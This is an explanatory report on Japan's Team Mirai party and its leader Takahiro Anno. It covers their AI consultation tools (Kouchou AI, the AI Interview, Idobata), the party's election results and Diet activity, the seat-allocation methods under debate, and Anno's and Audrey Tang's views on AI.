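Nishio tried to make use of the suggestions that the party had not adopted. He had GPT-4o read 9,688 of the proposed changes and extract the problems that concerned the proposers. It found 18,967, at a cost of about $32. This seems a sensible use of the material, since people often know what is wrong without knowing what a manifesto should promise to do about it. When Nishio fed the list into Kouchou AI, however, the software extracted opinions from it again and produced 21,348, even though nobody had submitted anything new. A count of "extracted opinions" therefore depends on how the software divides the text, and it can exceed the number of people who contributed or even the number of points they made.

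### The Mirai AI Interview

The Mirai AI Interview, a later Team Mirai tool, asks people why they hold their views. A chatbot that files suggestions increases the number submitted but may not reveal much about the reasons behind them. The party sets up a topic and posts a link on social media, and anyone who follows it can have a written conversation with an AI interviewer. The app then publishes the conversation anonymously.

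Schneier and Sanders describe an interview from 18 October 2025 about a bill to reduce the number of seats in the Diet, Japan's parliament. The interviewer first asked whether the respondent agreed with the reduction. The respondent did, so it asked why a smaller Diet would be closer to what the public wants. It then asked what they would think if the cut applied only to the seats filled by proportional representation. After about two dozen replies, the respondent lost patience with the details of the electoral system. Their real point was that the Diet had to show it could reform itself, and that cutting seats was a way to do this that everyone would understand.

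An ordinary poll would have recorded this person as a supporter of the bill. The interview showed that they didn't really care about the number of seats, which is useful to a legislator who might offer another reform. But the interview took forty minutes, and the respondent had to resist the interviewer's questions to make the point.

By 7 December 2025, the app's dashboard showed more than 8,200 interviews on about 15 topics, totalling about 5,000 hours, or an average of about 37 minutes each. But Schneier and Sanders looked through the published sessions and found that most were short and that some people were not answering seriously. A few very long interviews could have raised the average, and the dashboard may also have counted time when the page was open but nobody was typing.

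The consultation on the Diet supports the second explanation. It took roughly 1,600 hours, nearly a third of the total, and produced just over 36,000 messages from people and the AI together, or one message every two and a half minutes or more. In the interview of 18 October, a message took about 50 seconds, assuming the AI wrote about as many as the respondent. The 5,000 hours are therefore a poor measure of how much people had to say.

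An AI-generated summary reduced those 36,000 messages to 13 main findings, with dozens of citations to individual interviews. The citations let sceptical readers check what someone actually wrote, which a plain summary would not.

### Anno's answers on bias and control

Anno's answer to self-selection is that he uses the tools to find a range of views, not to count votes. This works well for Idobata, where a suggestion can be worth adopting however few people made it. It works less well for a question like the size of the Diet, where a politician would reasonably want to know how many people agree. And if only people who dislike chatbots hold an opinion, chatbot conversations will not include it, however wide the range of views they collect.

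Anno gives much the same answer to the worry that AI may summarise people's opinions incompletely or with a slant, but it is weaker here because declining to count opinions does not help if the software has changed them, as it did in the bulky rubbish case. Publishing the prompts, as Tokyo did, is a better safeguard, and letting readers see the original text is better still. Nishio wanted Kouchou AI to display the text behind each extracted opinion, but the developers had disabled this feature for X posts because X's rules forbid republishing them.

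Anno chooses which of Idobata's proposals enter the manifesto, and he doesn't have to accept any, however many suggestions he receives. He doesn't see this as a defect. In a TBS report about his work for Koike, whose headline Nishio preserves, he said he wanted politicians to make "comprehensive" decisions with a broad view. On this view, somebody has to weigh proposals against one another, and voters can hold that person responsible for the result. This is a reasonable defence of representative government, but it leaves contributors dependent on Anno's willingness to listen.

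### What Anno learned from Join

Taiwan had tried to reduce that dependence with a rule for Join, a government website where citizens and permanent residents can propose policies. If a proposal gains 5,000 supporters within 60 days, the responsible department must answer in writing within two months. According to Anno's slides, Join has 1.5 million registered users in a country of about 23 million. By January 2025, 346 proposals had gained enough support, and the government had adopted 172 of them, about half.

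Most proposals never got that far. In *Interview with Takahiro Anno! Digital Democracy*, Nishio puts the total at more than 10,000, which would mean that the government adopted fewer than 2 per cent, about the same as the rate for Idobata's bot. Unlike Idobata's users, Join users knew in advance how much support would guarantee an answer.

Anno admired the rule and the site's simplicity, but he thought Join did little to deepen discussion. vTaiwan, an older consultation process run by civic technologists, brought officials, experts and affected groups together to work towards agreement. Anno credited it with results on ride-sharing and same-sex marriage, but it was more complicated than Join, which discouraged people from taking part.

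In February 2025, after his team visited Taiwan, Anno reported that people there were using the Join platform less. It had lost its best-known champion when Tang left the government, and it had also lost its engineering support. He concluded that a platform has to keep working without a charismatic leader, and that it should run automatically because governments may not keep paying people to moderate discussions. He also concluded that politicians have to act visibly on what they hear to keep participants from tiring.

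In his slides, he proposed a platform based on these lessons. It would collect discussion from X, YouTube and other places where people already talk, because a new website would probably go unused. Official status would encourage participation, since people would know how the government was going to use their contributions. AI would keep running costs down, and verifying participants' identities with My Number cards could protect the process from manipulation. Participants would first vote on which issues to discuss, then examine the most important ones before working on specific proposals.

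Team Mirai's tools follow part of this plan. The AI Interview finds its respondents through social media and needs no human moderator. But automation has not solved the problem of fatigue, because a chatbot can collect thousands of suggestions far more easily than a party can act on them. The party also has not yet shown that it could manage without its own well-known leader. When Schneier and Sanders spoke to Anno in November 2025, he was a member of the Diet, decided which suggestions to accept, and was still the AI Interview's lead engineer.

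## Team Mirai in elections and parliament, and Anno's views on AI

Team Mirai grew out of "Team Anno", the volunteers and engineers who had worked on Anno's 2024 campaign for governor. Anno founded the party on 8 May 2025, ten weeks before an election for the upper house of the Diet. Japanese election law requires a new group with no sitting members to field at least ten candidates to compete for the national proportional seats. Team Mirai fielded 15, many of whom had supported Anno the year before.

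In its 2025 election bulletin, the party called itself the youngest new party in Japan. It promised economic growth through AI, heavy investment in raising children, and an end to politics behind closed doors. It also said it took no corporate donations and held no fundraising parties. Voters could call an AI with questions about the party's policies, as they could in 2024.

### Why proportional representation suited the party

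Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and lost, with 2.3 per cent of the vote. In the 2025 upper house election, Team Mirai won a similar share, 2.6 per cent, which was enough for one seat, and Anno took it. Voters fill 50 seats from national party lists at each upper house election, so Team Mirai could combine the votes of small numbers of supporters across Japan. Passing 2 per cent also gave the group legal status as a political party and a share of public subsidies.

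The lower house works similarly, except that voters fill its 176 proportional seats in 11 regional blocks. In the election of 8 February 2026, Team Mirai stood in eight of these blocks. It had aimed for five seats and won 11.

| Election | Type of seat | Votes | Share | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper house, July 2025 | National list | 1,517,890 | 2.6% | 1 of 50 |
| Upper house, July 2025 | Prefectural | 956,674 | 1.62% | 0 of 75 |
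| Lower house, February 2026 | Regional lists | 3,813,749 | 6.66% | 11 of 176 |
| Lower house, February 2026 | Single-member districts | 156,853 | 0.28% | 0 of 289 |

The party has won all its seats from party lists. A party with 7 per cent support in every district would win roughly 7 per cent of the list seats but none of the 289 district seats.

The party's votes in the Kinki block, around Osaka, entitled it to two more seats, but it had no eligible candidates to fill them. On 3 February, five days before the election, news broke that the first candidate on its Kinki list had been a sales manager at the AI company alt Inc., where an accounting fraud had led to executives' arrests. Team Mirai said it had not known about this, cancelled the nomination and took the candidate off the list two days later. The remaining candidates were also standing in single-member districts, and none won the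 10 per cent of the district vote that a losing candidate needs to take a list seat. The two seats went to the Centrist Reform Alliance and the Japan Innovation Party.

The scandal explains at most one of the two lost seats, since the withdrawn candidate could have filled only one. The party would have lost the other anyway, because it had relied on candidates who were unlikely to reach 10 per cent in a district.

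### The plan to cut proportional seats

In October 2026, negotiators from three parties, including the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), agreed on a plan to remove 31 of the 176 proportional seats. J-CAST ニュース's *「新人や新しい政党が出てきにくくなる」安野貴博氏、比例31削減に反対* (2026) reports that Anno opposed the cut, arguing that it would make it harder for newcomers and new parties to emerge. But he approved of another part of the plan, which would change how votes are converted into seats.

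Japan now uses the D'Hondt method. Officials divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the highest results. The plan would replace this with a modified Sainte-Laguë method, which in its usual form divides by 1.4, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Because these divisors rise faster, a large party's claim to each additional seat weakens more quickly. In this invented block with ten seats, the change gives the smallest party a seat:

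| Party | Votes | Seats under D'Hondt | Seats under modified Sainte-Laguë |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 300,000 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 130,000 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 70,000 | 0 | 1 |

Under D'Hondt, A wins the tenth seat because its votes divided by six come to about 83,000, more than D's 70,000. Under the other method, D wins it because A's figure for a sixth seat is about 45,000 (500,000 divided by 11), while D's figure for a first seat is 50,000 (70,000 divided by 1.4).

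Anno objected that the cut would outweigh this improvement and widen the overall gap between votes and seats. Proportional seats would fall from 38 to 33 per cent of the chamber. A party with 6.66 per cent of the vote could expect about ten of the remaining 145 seats, compared with about 12 of the present 176. Anno had an interest in keeping these seats, since his party has won no other kind, but the same arithmetic applies to any small party whose supporters are spread across the country.

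In its 2025 AI Interview, Team Mirai had asked the public about an earlier bill to shrink the Diet. The reasons J-CAST ニュース quotes from Anno concern the voting system, not the public's answers in those interviews.

### Who votes for Team Mirai

*The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star, reports that exit polls showed Team Mirai did especially well among city dwellers in their 40s and 50s. The Economist's *Debugging democracy* (2026) describes the party's base as younger urban professionals, but the exit polls are better evidence of voters' ages. The party's youthful image may come partly from its candidates, whose average age was 40, compared with 55 for members of the lower house.

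Tax policy probably won Team Mirai many of these votes. It was the only party to oppose cutting the consumption tax, preferring to lower the social insurance premiums that working people pay. Voters who worried about public debt or paid high premiums therefore had a reason to choose it even if they did not care about digital democracy. Tobias Harris, who runs the advisory firm Japan Foresight, thought the party's problem-solving, "neither left nor right" approach may also have attracted people.

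This complicates Tang's account of the party's rise. After the 2025 election, Tang said that Team Mirai had run explicitly on plurality, broad listening, bridge-building and depolarisation, "essentially the book's platform". Those ideas matter to the people who run the party. When the New York Times visited Anno's office in February 2026, Tang's phrase "plurality is here" was written on the whiteboard. But the platform also included tax cuts for parents, driverless buses and more money for science, which people could support without reading Tang and Weyl's book.

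By then the party's chatbot had received nearly 39,000 questions and almost 6,200 suggestions. These messages equal only about 1 per cent of the party's votes, so, as in 2024, few of its voters can have used the tools. The party had about 2,600 registered members and won more than 1,400 votes per member.

### What the party does with its seats

The LDP holds 316 of the 465 seats in the lower house, so it can pass bills there without Team Mirai's 11 votes. Team Mirai cannot introduce a bill there alone, because that requires the support of at least 20 members. It therefore has to persuade other parties, and it decides case by case whether to support the government. In December 2025 it voted for the government's supplementary budget after the LDP agreed to measures on digitalisation. In July 2026 Anno urged the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to abandon her planned consumption tax cut.

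The party spends part of its public subsidy on software. Its Nagatacho Engineer Team, named after the Tokyo district where the Diet meets, builds tools to make politics easier to follow. Mirai Gikai ("Mirai Diet"), which the team launched in October 2025, lists bills, shows how far each has progressed and uses AI to restate their legal language in ordinary Japanese. This saves readers time, but a mistake in the restatement could mislead people who never open the bill.

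Marumie (roughly "in full view"), launched the same month, displays a political organisation's income and spending. It connects to bank accounts and credit cards, so the figures are nearly up to date, but it can show only the accounts that a politician chooses to connect. A diagram shows how income such as donations is divided among expenses such as rent, wages and advertising, with wider bands for larger amounts. The code is open source, so other parties can use it. Another tool, the Action Board, suggests tasks that supporters can do for the party and records the ones they complete.

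Anno's main work with other parties has been a study group on AI and democracy, which he leads with the LDP's Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister. Tang was a guest when it began in October 2025. In an undated speech that appears to come from this visit, Tang told Diet members how Taiwan had dealt with scam advertisements that used fake videos of celebrities. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and, from the thousands who volunteered, chose about 400 people who were representative of the population. They talked online in groups of ten, and AI helped share out speaking time. More than 85 per cent then supported a package of measures, and the legislature passed a law within months.

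Tang recommended separating the two stages of such a process. Anyone should be able to help decide which problems to discuss, but a representative sample should work towards agreement on what to do, because volunteers can skew the result. Elected leaders would then write the detailed policy. Team Mirai's chatbots suit the first stage, but they have no equivalent of the sample of 400.

The study group's own results have been more modest than Tang's examples. Its proposal of July 2026, which 18 members of seven parties supported, mostly concerns how the Diet works:

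- Staff would use AI to summarise documents and help draft bills, with a person checking the output.
- Members would receive papers by email instead of fax, and could use computers and tablets in the main chamber.
- Members who could not attend because of childbirth, illness or caring duties might take part remotely.
- Citizens could file petitions electronically, proving who they were with a My Number card.

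Members had good reason to start with such basic changes. In 2019, 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries already allowed computers and tablets in both main sessions and committees. The Diet could do the same through an agreement between parties, without a new law. But of the four changes, only electronic petitions would give the public a new way to be heard. When the group was founded, it also planned to discuss deepfakes, foreign interference in elections and mass-produced comments in public consultations, but its proposal contains no measures against them. Broad listening uses AI to group opinions, and mass-produced comments could directly harm it because AI can write opinions just as easily.

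Anno and his colleagues took the proposal to the speakers of both houses on 24 July. In October the LDP drafted a plan to allow tablets in the main chamber, and Anno cheered at length on X, according to J-CAST ニュース. The LDP's plan was still a draft, and the timing does not show that the study group inspired it.

By late 2026 Team Mirai was an established small party with little formal power. When reporters asked Anno in September whether Takaichi had offered him a cabinet post, he said nobody had called, according to J-CAST ニュース. The party had no seats in local assemblies but planned to contest local elections in early 2027.

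Team Mirai had also begun publishing its internal goals. 日本時事新聞's *チームみらいが党の目標「OKR」を公開* (2026) reports that the party's 11 departments set 77 targets for October to December. By 30 October the party rated four as achieved and 44 as on track. The offices of its 12 Diet members had set another 97 targets, which the party would assess monthly. Few parties give the public this much to check, although Team Mirai sets and assesses the targets itself.

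### Do other parties use broad listening?

Tang said in 2025 that Japan's ruling party and its two largest opposition parties were all using broad listening, and that they could now consult people in deliberating groups instead of polling them individually.

Little evidence supports a claim this broad. Komeito, then in the ruling coalition, adopted a tool Anno developed, but it was an AI fact-checker for claims on social media. The seven parties in the study group have shown interest in digital reform, which is different from using software to hear the public. Even a party that used Kouchou AI would not be doing what Tang described, because the tool's contributors do not deliberate with one another.

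Tang also uses the term loosely. When a journalist asked in *2025 07 22 interview with nikkei asia* (2025) whether broad listening was spreading, Tang pointed to Community Notes, which helps readers judge posts but does not help politicians hear the public. The feature lets users of X and other platforms add corrections to posts, and it displays a note when people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Tang said that millions of people use it every day and that Polis had inspired its design.

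### What Anno thinks about AI

Anno expects AI to change almost everything. "AI is like fire," he told the New York Times in February 2026. In a television interview that July, reported in News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are Run, Says Mirai Leader*, he said the change could equal or exceed the Industrial Revolution. He reasoned that people can now buy "thinking intelligence" cheaply, so governments will have to rethink policy in many fields.

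Anno thinks Japan is well placed to benefit from AI because its shrinking, ageing population means it needs machines to do more of the work, and labour shortages make people less afraid of losing their jobs. He also argues that Japanese people associate AI with Doraemon, the friendly robot cat from a popular manga, rather than the Terminator. "Japanese people do not fear AI," he said. That is a generalisation about a whole country, and liking a cartoon robot is weak evidence of how people would react if AI replaced them at work.

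In its 2026 manifesto, Team Mirai proposed making Japan an "AI-driven state", with its own advanced AI industry and more investment in robotics and self-driving vehicles. The party also wanted the government to offer people the benefits they are due without waiting for them to apply. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) expresses a similar ambition in its subtitle, "Japan's Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation".

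Anno's most specific public warnings about AI concern cyberattacks. In an October 2026 video interview with the business publication Toyo Keizai, after a wave of attacks on Japanese companies, local governments and infrastructure, he said he expected the worst attacks using new AI models to come later. He wanted stronger public cybersecurity agencies, which pay far less than the private sector, and more freedom for ethical hackers, who test systems to protect them. He also suggested considering planned shutdowns, presumably of vulnerable computer systems rather than AI models.

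As a leader of the study group, he also signed a founding statement about AI's risks to democracy, including disinformation and manipulation of public opinion. The group's July proposal calls for human checks, activity logs and political neutrality when Diet staff use AI. These safeguards would apply to AI use within the Diet, not to the companies that develop the most powerful models.

Anno's reported remarks in these interviews do not address whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and neither do the party's main manifesto proposals on AI. He clearly wants Japan to adopt AI faster, but he does not say in the interviews whether companies should develop more capable models faster, more slowly or at the present pace. His silence is not evidence that he thinks the danger is small, since interviewers mostly asked him about elections, the economy and government. His novel *Circuit Switcher*,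 about a businessperson held captive in a self-driving car, shows that he has at least imagined the technology being turned against people.

Tang talks more than Anno about who controls AI, and starts from its effect on relationships between people rather than from what it can do for Japan's economy and government. In the speech to Diet members, Tang called social media recommendation systems "parasitic AI" that profits from division. Tang also advised against pursuing a single model that "sees all and solves all", preferring many local systems that look after relationships, like the *kami*, or spirits, of particular places in Japan. Boston Global Forum's *Audrey Tang calls for AI to be trained in spirit of cooperation* quotes Tang as calling training "civic care" into AI agents a great challenge "facing all of us".

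Tang does not give a clear answer about the pace of development either. In the same speech, Tang said that the real question was not whether to accelerate or brake but who has the steering wheel. However, a public that controls development still has to decide how fast it should go, and may direct it badly if it moves too fast.

In 2026 Tang described broad listening as Team Mirai's way "to align AI with Japanese society". This is a fair description of the party's aims if it means that the public should influence AI policy. It would be misleading as a description of the party's software, which politicians can use to learn what people want but which does not change how the underlying models behave.

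### Criticisms of the party

Anno made his most damaging mistake of the 2025 campaign on 17 June, when he questioned in a post whether health insurance should pay for medicine that relieves asthma attacks if patients had not taken preventive treatment. Many people objected, and some doubted that the party knew enough to make decisions about life and death. Anno apologised eight days later. He said he had never meant to worry patients, but maintained that an ageing country faces hard choices about medical spending. The public did correct him, but through ordinary outrage on social media and only after his post had frightened people who depend on the medicine.

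The AI fact-checker drew a different objection. Professional fact-checkers are supposed to be non-partisan, and experts in the field said a governing party could use such a tool to suppress speech. Anno replied that he did not believe it would directly lead to suppression. His answer does not address neutrality. Even if the software worked as designed, a party could use it to check its opponents' false claims accurately while ignoring its own.

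Critics also describe Team Mirai as technocratic, meaning that it treats political disputes as problems for experts to solve. Its 2026 candidates had degrees from universities such as Tokyo and Berkeley and had worked at companies such as IBM and Sony. Anno calls himself "neither right nor left", and one voter told The Economist that the only thing the party really values is "the facts".

Facts alone cannot settle some of Team Mirai's policies. For example, the party wants patients of every age to pay 30 per cent of their medical costs, with tax credits to protect people on low incomes. Many older patients now pay less than that, so the change would shift costs from workers to older people. Deciding whether this is fair takes a value judgment, even though data can show how much money it would save.

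Anno answers the charge of technocracy with broad listening, which lets people without expertise question and change the party's proposals. Schneier and Sanders support him in *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026), presenting the party's rise as evidence that technology can strengthen democracy. They point out that the AI interviewer explains a subject during the conversation, so voters can contribute without first becoming policy experts. But if older patients are less likely to talk to a chatbot, the party could still hear too little from the people who would pay more for medical care.
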